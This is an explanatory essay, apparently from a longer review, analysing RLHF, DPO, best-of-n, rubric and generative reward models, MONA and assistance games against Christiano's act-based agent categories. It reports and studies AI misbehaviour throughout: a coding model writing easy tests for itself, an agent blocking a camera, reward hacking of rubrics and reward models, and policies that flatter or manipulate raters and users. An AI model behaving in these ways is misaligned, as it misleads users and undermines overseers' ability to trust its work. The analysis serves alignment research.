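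If developers instead add up the scores for each turn, they risk the receipt problem. To avoid it, they would need to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that he and Marklund developed for this. It fits a reward function and a value function to the same comparisons, and scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. Knox and colleagues' regret model could also do this, but they say that fitting it to tasks as complex as conversation is still a research problem. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly.

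Giving the whole conversation a single score removes the reward for collecting receipts, since a rater would mark down a conversation that produced ten copies of a receipt and no refund. But training then reinforces every turn that contributed to the score, including turns that mainly influenced the rater. The assistant could spend its early turns persuading the customer that store credit is as good as money, then obtain store credit. The programming model did something similar when it wrote easy tests for itself.

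In Farquhar and colleagues' formal description, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward for it, while ordinary reinforcement learning over a whole episode gives it an incentive to control all later states and rewards too. If those later states include a user's beliefs and mood, the agent gains by managing them. Training can also use an intermediate horizon of a fixed number of steps. In the camera experiment, a longer horizon generally improved performance and made blocking the camera more likely.

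RLHF can therefore stop being act-based without any change to its raters, comparisons or reward model. If developers use a reward model fitted to single answers to train an agent over fifty turns, the scores still predict what a rater would say about each turn. But the agent now has a reason to take an action that the rater would mark down, if it leads to enough high ratings afterwards. None of Christiano's three definitions describes such an agent, because under each of them the agent chooses its current action by what the user would say about it, or by whether the user would approve of it or prefer it.

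## What training the policy on the score adds

The reward model only scores the answers that the policy writes, so a system's category also depends on how training uses the scores. Training on the same reward model can produce a policy that behaves much like the reference model it started from, or one that gives the highest-scoring answer every time, depending mainly on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

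### The penalised objective and its optimum

For each prompt, training looks for the policy that maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. To calculate it, one divides the policy's probability for an answer by the reference model's probability, takes the logarithm, and averages over the policy's answers. The result is zero if the two models agree on every probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would seldom give. β sets the cost of moving. (It is a different quantity from the earlier βs for rationality and conflation.)

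Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible policy in a few steps. Let π(y) be the policy's probability for an answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the score. The objective is the sum over all answers of

π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise, the sum of

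π(y) × [log(π(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

π(y) × log(π(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

The terms ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) are not probabilities, because they don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

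Suppose a user asks for an opinion on her short story. The reference model gives a frank critique 70% of the time, a polite one 25% of the time and a rave review 5% of the time. Raters enjoy praise, so the reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 3.

| Answer | Reference model | Score | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank critique | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.29 | under 0.001 |
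| Polite critique | 0.25 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | under 0.001 |
| Rave | 0.05 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.42 | over 0.999 |

With a strong penalty (β = 10), the policy closely imitates the reference model, while with a weak one (β = 0.2) it is an approval maximiser that raves about every story. At β = 1, the best policy is a compromise, the mixture in the table, which has an average score of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, for a total of 0.87. Staying with the reference model would give an average score of 0.40 and no penalty. Always raving would score 3, but the penalty would also be about 3, for a total near zero.

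β = 1 also has a simple meaning in terms of the raters, because a gap between two scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds. If they prefer one answer to another by 4 to 1, the policy's odds of giving it are 4 times the reference model's. At β = 0.5, the odds go up by a factor of 4 twice over, or 16. At β = 0.1, they go up by a factor of 4 ten times over, or about a million. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts and 0.1 for most other tasks. At settings like these, the best policy can almost always follow a preference that a fifth of raters do not share.

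Training may stop well short of this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. The most common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far the policy moves at each step. So whether a system is nearer to imitation or to approval maximisation depends on both β and when its developers stopped training.

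Developers can also aim for the same optimum without a separate reward model. The formula for π* can be rearranged to give the score, r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on raters' comparisons. The two methods can give different results in practice. Nika and colleagues prove, in their simplified setting, that if the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more data does not remove, whereas adjusting β can shrink the corresponding error in DPO. The ratio between the policy and the reference model still defines a score, so the question of what the score means applies to DPO too.

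### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, the score as evidence, and training as a way to approximate the updated distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states and describes it as a known result.

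In the short story example, subtracting 3 from every score doesn't affect training, and it lets us treat exp(score) as the probability that a rater accepts an answer. That probability is 5% for the frank critique, 14% for the polite one and 100% for the rave. Suppose a program draws an answer from the reference model, shows it to this rater, and draws again after every rejection. The accepted answers will be 29% frank, 29% polite and 42% raves, as in the column for β = 1. So at β = 1 the policy answers like the reference model with the rejected answers removed.

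Weakening the penalty has the same effect as strengthening the evidence. At β = 0.2, the formula gives the same result as requiring five independent raters to accept the answer. This is reasonable if raters make unrelated mistakes. But five raters who share a weakness for praise will all accept the rave because of it, and the formula still counts their agreement as five separate pieces of evidence.

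On this reading, the policy imitates the reference model, which learned from the demonstrations and the much larger pretraining corpus. The raters only select among answers that model might have written. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the policy does too, however high the answer's score. But language models give almost every string some small probability, so this rules out very little.

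Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments on translation, dialogue and other tasks in which text became less fluent and more repetitive. They argue that collapse would be a problem even if the score captured people's preferences perfectly, because a language model should produce a range of answers. They also cite a method that works about as well as RLHF and matches a target distribution, but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They think RLHF works because it matches the target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

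Christiano's Arthur always takes the action with the highest expected rating, so he does by design what they call a failure. They have therefore identified a real difference between penalised RLHF and approval-direction, but they have not shown that RLHF is imitation, because the Bayesian description is equally correct at every β. At β = 0.2, the policy is still the reference model updated on evidence, although it now gives almost every user an answer that the reference model gave one user in twenty. Calling this imitation would tell us very little about how the system behaves.

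Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It does not explain why the average score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in experiments at Anthropic, and it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Imitating the answers that raters chose

In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that RLHF imitates the answers that raters chose.

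Their proof starts with a policy of the form ref(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z, which is the optimum for β = 1. They fit its scores by ordinary imitation, looking for the ones that make the chosen answers as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, the loss for each chosen answer is

−r(chosen) + log(average of exp(r) over the reference model's answers)

Nobody can compute this average over every possible answer, so Xiao and colleagues replace the reference model with one that gives only the two answers in the comparison, each with probability one half. The loss then becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) plus a constant, which is the Bradley-Terry loss. On this account, fitting the reward model is already imitation learning. The reinforcement learning stage then trains a network to copy the resulting policy, so that answers can be generated with little compute.

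The replacement makes a large difference. If raters always compare the same two answers, and the reference model gives each of them half the time, the theorem holds exactly. For example, if 80% of raters choose the first answer, the policy at β = 1 gives it 80% of the time. With more than two answers, the theorem generally fails. In the short-story example, suppose raters compare pairs drawn at random from the reference model and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The chosen answers will be 59% frank critiques, 32% polite ones and 9% raves. A policy that imitated them would produce the same 9% of raves, whereas the RLHF optimum at β = 1 produces 42%. Choosing the better of two random draws can at most double an answer's probability, but multiplying by exp(score/β) can raise it by any factor. The gap widens at the smaller values of β that Rafailov and colleagues used.

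The experiments in the paper mostly test a new training method, direct imitation learning (DIL), which avoids the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the ones people had chosen. If a model imitated the chosen answers perfectly, any judge would prefer its answers half the time. GPT-4 preferred DIL's answers 60% of the time for summaries and 65% for dialogue, compared with 58% and 59% for DPO's. Both methods therefore did something other than match the chosen answers, and GPT-4 judged the results to be better overall.

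Xiao and colleagues attribute part of this to the direction in which each method measures divergence. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers penalises a model for missing any of them, so the model spreads its probability widely. RLHF penalises the policy for giving answers that are unlikely under the target distribution, so the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring answers. With unlimited data and computation, both methods would reach the same result, so the practical advantage of RLHF comes from not imitating the whole distribution.

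Another of their results fits the imitation reading poorly. During training with DPO, which they also classify as imitation of the chosen answers, the probability of those answers fell. DPO still widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers because the probability of the rejected ones fell faster. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 28% to 22% after DPO but rose to 32% after DIL, which lowered the chosen answers' probability least. The researchers think the fall in that probability explains the difference in scores. These results are good evidence that imitation can be a useful design goal, but they suggest that existing methods did not fully achieve it.

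Even if the theorem held without qualification, RLHF would not be imitation in Christiano's sense. Usually a language model writes the answers and a rater only picks among them, so the "expert" is the model and the rater together, not a user acting alone.

### Best-of-n and the original recipe

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to Arthur in current practice, and it doesn't train the policy. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This is Arthur's procedure, except that the list of options is shorter and the reward model predicts quicker judgements than Hugh's.

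In the short-story example, the system raves if any of the n drafts is a rave, and gives the frank critique only if all the drafts are frank. With 4 drafts, users get the frank critique 24% of the time, the polite one 57% and the rave 19%. With 100 drafts, they get the rave more than 99% of the time. The number of drafts has much the same role as β, and with a single draft the system behaves like the reference model. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the results would be the same if the rave scored 1.1 instead of 3.

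Best-of-n also resembles filtering, in which a system discards unacceptable outputs and draws again. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering as another way to sample from an updated reference model, so best-of-n can be read as imitation too. The language model imitates text, the reward model supplies approval, and the developers decide how much each counts by choosing n.

The important difference between best-of-n and RLHF is when they use the reward model's score. Best-of-n estimates a rating each time it answers, so it is approval-directed in how it chooses. RLHF uses the ratings only during training, to adjust the policy. The trained policy answers without the reward model, but it is the product of many past choices that earned high predicted approval.

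### Whether approval-direction avoids maximising

Critics have long doubted that approval-direction is an alternative to maximising something. *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice's page of notes on the dispute, collects several objections. The main one is that an agent taking the most highly rated action is still maximising a score, so it should have the same reasons to trick its overseer as any other maximiser. One possible reply is that the agent would do something else because the overseer would disapprove of maximising, but until someone specifies the mathematics of that alternative, it may turn out to be maximisation again.

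The notes also summarise Christiano's answers, which relied on three features. RLHF lacks the first, approval of the agent's internal steps, and does not guarantee the second, an overseer smarter than the agent. The third is that the agent chooses one action at a time, so it will carry out a harmful sequence only if every action in it earns high approval. RLHF on single answers keeps this protection.

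Some defenders of approval-direction distinguish a policy that does what a predictor recommends at each step from one that training selected because it obtains a large signal. If the predictor is slightly wrong, the first policy makes slightly wrong choices, but the process hasn't searched for the predictor's worst errors.

Both sides are partly right, because "maximise" can mean picking the best of a few answers or searching all possible answers for the highest score. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores one strange answer 2 points above everything else, and the reference model gives this answer once in a million times. Best-of-10 returns it about 10 times in a million, and the RLHF optimum at β = 1 gives it about 7 times in a million. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives it 99.8% of the time. All three cases involve the same reward model with the same error, and all three favour high scores.

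It seems reasonable to use "approval-direction" for choosing among options that someone might have considered, and "approval maximisation" for a search that can find the strange answer. There is no sharp boundary between them. Reinforcement learning finds such an answer only if the policy happens to produce it, or something partway towards it that already scores well. But training samples a very large number of answers and builds on what worked before, so it is much better at finding errors in the score than choosing among ten independent drafts. We would expect such a search to produce the overoptimisation that has been measured, in which scores keep rising as quality falls.

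### Which evaluator judges the plan

For some dangers, which evaluation an agent maximises matters more than whether it maximises. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes three designs. A standard reinforcement learner predicts the reward it will receive and acts to increase it, so it has an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward. An observation-utility agent rates its plans with its current utility function, so it usually gives a low rating to a plan to rewrite that function. An approval-directed agent applies the same idea with a person's judgement in place of the utility function, and seeks approval for each action instead of planning to maximise approval overall.

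Steven Byrnes restates the distinction in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for training such agents, which Byrnes doubts would work very well.) An agent that acts to get a high evaluation from a person can gain by deceiving or manipulating her. If the person as she is now evaluates the agent's plans, she will reject a plan to brainwash her, even though she would be delighted with the agent afterwards.

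Byrnes thinks that people sometimes work in the second way. His example is Alex, who admires an honest man called Hugh and takes pride in his own honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But the plan repels him because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it now, before it could fool the real Hugh. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a general intelligence can work this way, but he says he doesn't know whether it leads to a safe AI.

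He discusses two problems that Demski raised. The first is that an AI might consider billions of plans, far too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which may differ from her. The second is that the substitute limits the system to plans the overseer could understand, much as Hugh's judgement limited Arthur's chess.

### A frozen reward model

A reward model is a learned substitute of this kind. Its weights are frozen during a typical run of policy training, so the policy's answers cannot make it give later answers higher scores. No rater reads the answers either, so the policy gains nothing from changing anyone's preferences. On these points, RLHF falls on the safer side of Demski's distinction.

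It falls on the other side when we consider what the reward model evaluates. In Byrnes's account, the overseer evaluates a plan before it can affect her. An RLHF rater evaluates an answer after reading it and being affected by it. If the user with the short story were asked beforehand whether an assistant should praise stories regardless of their quality, she would probably say no. But after reading a rave review of her own story, she might well prefer it to the frank critique. Raters supply the second kind of judgement, and the reward model learns to predict it. An accurate reward model will therefore give a high score to an answer that misleads its reader, even when the model's weights are frozen and no actual reader is there to be misled.

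Side-by-side comparison protects against one narrow form of influence. If an answer put raters in a good mood that raised their opinion of both answers equally, their preference would not change. But an answer still gains an advantage if its influence on raters makes it look better or the alternative look worse.

The policy can also exploit reward-model errors that no rater would make. Demski discusses a system that learns from examples to recognise bridge-building and then uses that classifier as its goal. The system could satisfy the classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of its own camera. Its designers could add examples of this trick marked as failures, but they would have to anticipate every such trick, because the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed. A frozen reward model has the same problem during policy training, because the policy keeps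 changing but the reward model was trained only on the kinds of answer that existed when raters made their comparisons.

Developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. This should correct errors that raters notice, such as a high score for gibberish, but it will not correct a preference for raves, because raters will confirm it each time. Demski gives the general reason that if people label the examples of bridge-building, "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. No further example can favour the intended meaning, since people would have to label that example too. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a similar concern that if what Alex imagines Hugh approving of drifts away from what is actually good, nothing in the arrangement corrects the drift.

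### What the policy itself learns

A policy trained to score highly is not necessarily trying to get a high score. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally pursue reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and most of those need not be about reward.

His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the reward. Turner also rejected the argument that training selects for agents that want reward, because it selects equally for agents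 that want anything else that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish being in the bin. He pointed out that evolution selected animals for reproductive success but did not produce animals that aim at it.

Applied to RLHF, the argument separates two policies that might earn identical scores. One has learned a habit of praising stories warmly. The other works out what would score highly and writes that. Only the second resembles Arthur. The two would behave differently if the policy came across evidence that whoever scored this conversation disliked praise. The second policy would become frank, while the first would probably go on praising. (The evidence would have to be incidental, since either policy might treat a direct statement as an instruction.)

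Turner's argument concerned methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, including PPO. It does not apply to best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring output by design. Critics replied that the argument covers only a narrow class of agents, and that reward is the target for today's language models. Turner later qualified the argument for language models. The robot starts with no notion of reward, but a language model has read about graders, ratings and reinforcement learning before its first reward arrives. It may therefore already consider what a grader would like while it writes, in which case a high score strengthens that way of thinking too. In 2025, Turner wrote that RLHF may well have this effect and that the question is empirical.

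Even if he was right about the robot, his argument does not make a flawed score safe. A policy that praises every story out of habit misleads users as much as one that does so to get high ratings. The two would differ on unfamiliar requests, where the habit might not apply or might produce fairly arbitrary errors, while a policy that estimates ratings would look for whatever its new judge was likely to overrate.

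## How changing the evaluator or the reward changes the category

The classification so far applies to RLHF in which people compare finished answers and a reward model learns their choices. Developers have since used an AI to make the comparisons, replaced the rater's overall impression with a list of criteria, and, on some tasks, used a program to check whether the answer is right. Some of these changes replace the evaluator but leave RLHF in the same category, while others move it towards value learning or out of Christiano's scheme.

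### Written principles

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises answers or chooses between them using a fixed list of principles in ordinary language. Its choices supply the signal for training the policy. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credit Constitutional AI with pioneering the use of explicit principles to guide AI feedback.

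A reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices between answers predicts that judge's approval. The people who wrote the judge's principles never see the answers, so the score predicts their approval only to the extent that the judge applies the principles as they would.

A written principle has an advantage over ordinary rating because it records its author's opinion before any flattering answer can influence it. This is closer to the arrangement that Demski and Byrnes describe. But a principle covers only what its author thought of, and a judge still has to read each answer to apply it. A judge trained on human ratings may favor flattering answers, as the raters do.

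Constitutional AI is therefore still direct supervision, and under a weak penalty it is still approval maximisation, but the approval now comes from an AI interpreting rules that someone wrote.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, often written for one prompt. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. They represent a constitution as a prior distribution over possible criteria, P(R). A rubric comes from P(R | x), the distribution after the system has seen the prompt x. They caution that many of the systems they describe this way don't do exact Bayesian updating.

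A judge marks the answer on each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Here s is the mark on a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose a rubric for the short story gives 3 points for naming a real weakness, 2 for describing the plot accurately and 1 for encouragement. The polite critique earns 6 points and the frank critique 5. The rave, which raters liked best, now comes last with 3 points.

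A policy trained against this rubric might learn to add one trivial complaint to the rave, perhaps about the title. If the judge counts that as a real weakness, the rave also scores 6. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking, and interpret it as overfitting to one brittle version of the criteria. A rubric's wording and format can also change the scores. Yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while free-text criticism is more expressive but hard to turn into a number.

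Rubrics divide approval into judgments on separate criteria, which makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly. They do not turn the method into value learning, because whoever wrote the criteria and set the weights has already decided what matters.

The category is less clear when a system learns the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns from people's preferences to write a rubric for each research question. These rubrics then served as the reward for training an agent to write research reports. On every dimension of the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, they led to better reports than general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5.

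This goes some way towards value learning, because the model has to put into words what people were looking for when they chose. But a criterion can predict people's choices without being a good reason for them. For example, if raters tend to choose longer reports, "covers the subject at length" will predict their choices well. A developer can read that criterion and delete it, which is a practical advantage over an ordinary reward model.

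Some systems also use the policy's outputs to revise their rubrics as the policy improves. Shan and Shao warn that this risks feedback loops and gradual drift in the criteria. After enough revisions, it may be hard to say whose approval the policy is optimized for.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A standard reward model gives an answer a numerical score without writing out any reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains how this leads to shortcuts. If many of the preferred answers in the data are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A generative reward model is a language model that can write out its reasoning about the answers before judging them.

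That sounds closer to Hugh, who was supposed to consider an action at length. But much depends on what the model learns to predict. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one language model writes a chain of reasoning, and a second network reads it and scores each answer. Training fits the scores to people's rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. For three answers with scores a, b and c,

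P(A first, B second, C third) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c))

The first factor is the probability of choosing A from all three answers, and the second is the probability of choosing B from the remaining two. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The target is still the ranking that people gave, so a model that thinks for a long time is still predicting what a hurried rater would say, rather than what she would say if she had a long time to think. Suppose a reasoning model with access to the shop's codebase discovers that the elegant patch corrupts the accounts. If 80 of 100 programmers preferred that patch, training will penalise the model for acting on its discovery.

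*R-Align* (2026) identifies a related weakness. Recent work generally trains generative reward models to predict preference labels accurately, without checking whether their reasoning is valid. A model can therefore get a perfect score with invalid reasoning, as long as it predicts the expected label.

Generative reward models score much higher than classifiers, the standard kind, on some tasks. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most classifiers were right only about 70% of the time on mathematical reasoning, while generative models reached over 90%. A mathematical solution can be checked, so careful reasoning should usually agree with the labels. The result is good evidence that reasoning makes a reward model better at judging mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model would disagree with raters when they are wrong.

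The advantage also doesn't extend to every task. Most of the top models on benchmarks such as RewardBench are still classifiers, according to the same paper. Some generative judges also sometimes failed to produce valid scores, including one with 32 billion parameters whose output was invalid 46.7% of the time. *RRC* (2026) avoids this problem by asking a generative model to rank the answers, then constructing the reward from the ranking. In its experiments on six benchmarks, this gave more accurate and reliable rewards.

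Reasoning reward models predict approval better than other reward models, at least on some tasks. To bring them closer to approval-direction, developers would have to train them on judgments that people made after similar deliberation.

### Helping the rater

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is a way to obtain such verdicts. Each agent helps the user evaluate the next. It could help by finding information, summarising large amounts of data, examining an agent's internals or solving part of the evaluation problem.

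"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the agents that do them by reward modelling too.

Leike and colleagues compare this to a hierarchy of problems in logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a solution x and the user checks whether it satisfies a condition φ(x). With an assistant, the question can become whether there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y. The agent proposes x, the assistant replies with a y, such as an objection, and the user only has to judge the pair. Each additional assistant allows another alternation of "there is" and "for every".

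The proposal requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The user must also divide up the evaluation without omitting anything, because the new agent may optimise a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest that another agent could look for omissions. They leave open whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next. If each generation of assistants missed a tenth of the flaws that the previous one would have caught, evaluation after five generations would catch only 59% as many flaws as at the start. Training might instead make the process self-correcting, for example if agents learned to look for each other's mistakes.

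Giving the evaluator assistants is the most direct continuation of Christiano's approval-directed proposals. It keeps a person's verdict as the standard but moves that verdict closer to what she would prefer on reflection. Hindsight feedback does something similar by waiting for the outcome before she judges. The algorithm that trains the policy can stay the same, so a weak penalty would still produce a policy that maximises approval, though from a better-informed judge. The reward model may also need to see what the assistants found, or it will still be unable to distinguish between two shops that receive the same patch.

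### Keeping track of what the user wants

Assistance games are a formal way to build a value learner in Christiano's stricter sense. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but at first only the person knows what the reward depends on.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes what RLHF lacks compared with assistance games. In an assistance game, the assistant has to stay uncertain about the user's goal, predict how she will respond to its actions, and plan over many turns. Standard RLHF rewards a single highly rated answer, which discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant.

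The central calculation is another use of Bayes' rule. If θ is a possible aim, the assistant updates its belief after each thing the user does:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(what the user did | θ)

The last term models how people with a given aim behave, including their mistakes. It serves as the error model that Christiano considered the main difficulty of value learning, so an assistance game still faces that difficulty.

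Language models can already run a version of this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduced REVOIR, a method that needs no additional training. A language model proposes several aims the user might have and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then estimates the value of acting now and of asking a question first. To estimate the second, it simulates the user's possible replies and works out how much better it could act after each one. It asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify the question.

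Suppose the user with the short story asks for an opinion, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want criticism before submitting the story or to be sharing it for fun. A critique is worth 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so giving one immediately is worth 0.6 on average. Suppose no other immediate reply does better. Asking which she wants subtracts 0.1 but lets the assistant give a reply worth 1 in either case, for a total of 0.9, so it should ask. If she has already mentioned a submission deadline and the assistant is 95% sure that she wants criticism, an immediate critique is worth 0.96 on average, which is more than the 0.9 from asking, so it should give the critique without asking.

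REVOIR was tested on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences about milk or the order of serving. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

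Another test used ambiguous factual questions and let users correct the answers. REVOIR asked fewer clarifying questions here, because answering and waiting for a correction was often as informative as asking. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think did not have the same benefit, and beyond a low setting it led the model to ask very few clarifying questions.

All the users in these tests were language models. People checked 89 of the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer and agreed with 72. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing with real users is an important next step.

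REVOIR still relies on a learned score, since a language model estimates how well each action would serve each possible aim. But this score takes the aim as an input, whereas an RLHF reward model takes only a prompt and an answer. The smallest change that would make RLHF a value learner under the stricter definition seems to be a reward model that scores an answer given an aim, plus a way to infer the aim from evidence other than the rating.

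The strongest evidence with real people comes from a different setting, the video game Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant, without human ratings, to help build houses whose plans it couldn't see. The plan could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. A neural network predicted the plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure used these predictions to choose what to do. If the person broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

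Participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The researchers did not compare it with full RLHF, partly because a rater could hardly judge a single action such as a move to the left. The result therefore shows an advantage over imitation in a game where the goal is a specific arrangement of blocks, whereas most requests to a chatbot have no goal that clearly defined.

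Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which the assistant sees only the conversation and the judge checks whether the assistant has addressed the simulated user's goal.

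Whether such training counts as value learning depends on who supplies the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tried two sources, an outside judge and the simulated user. Rewards from either source improved a small assistant's performance. But a reward from the simulated user is still a form of approval, and an assistant could raise it by misleading the user. A judge who knows the hidden goal is harder to mislead, so Laidlaw and colleagues expected this reward to give the assistant less incentive to deceive. Some incentive remains, because the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

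Asking questions does not by itself show that an agent is doing value learning. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses verifiable rewards to train agents to ask for clarification, without requiring them to have an explicit belief about the user's aim.

### Rewards from results

Raters are most useful when there is no correct answer. Lambert gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can prove that one is better, whereas a question about who is president has a right answer. For mathematics and much programming, developers can check results directly, so they don't need a model of anyone's preferences.

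*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the policy on demonstrations. The policy then attempts problems, and a program gives each attempt a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. The program might run hidden tests on code or compare a final answer with the known solution. This procedure has no reward-model stage and, unlike DPO, needs no human comparisons.

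A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempts receive a signal of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

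Outcome rewards do not fit any of Christiano's three categories. The policy need not copy what a person would do. It does not learn what a person wants, because the developers have already specified the target. Nor does a model predict anyone's judgement of the act. If the tests check only that the shop's checkout page no longer crashes, the programmer's two-line fix and the elegant patch earn the same reward. Adding a check on the monthly accounts makes the elegant patch fail, even if programmers admire it.

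A test checks only the result, whereas an approval-directed overseer considers the action. A test therefore differs from approval given in advance, even though somebody decided what it should check. Code with the expected test answers copied into it would pass the tests, but a programmer who read it would reject it. The difference also helps the policy when a proof is strange but correct, because the proof still earns full reward, as AlphaGo's Move 37 would have done for leading to a win.

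Outcome rewards can also take training outside the act-based family, because they make every action that led to passing the tests more likely, whereas MONA would rely on an overseer's approval of each step. Under Shah's broader definition, outcome-based training still counts as narrow value learning wherever it produces the behaviour people want. Whether it does depends on the quality of the tests, not on what the policy has learned about its user.

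### How one developer combines them

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its models, shows how far a current pipeline can move from the original recipe. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, each through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. For easily verified tasks, simple rules or test cases can supply the reward.

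For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the standard reward model with a generative one and prepared training data with rubrics. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, so the same network learns both to answer and to evaluate answers. DeepSeek says this needed only a small set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new cases. It also says the scoring is highly robust, but gives no figures alongside that claim.

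In this design, the judge is no longer frozen, because training the network to answer may also change how it judges. Human approval also plays a smaller part. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help a person reach a verdict, but here the model gives the verdict itself, guided by rubrics and a few human examples.

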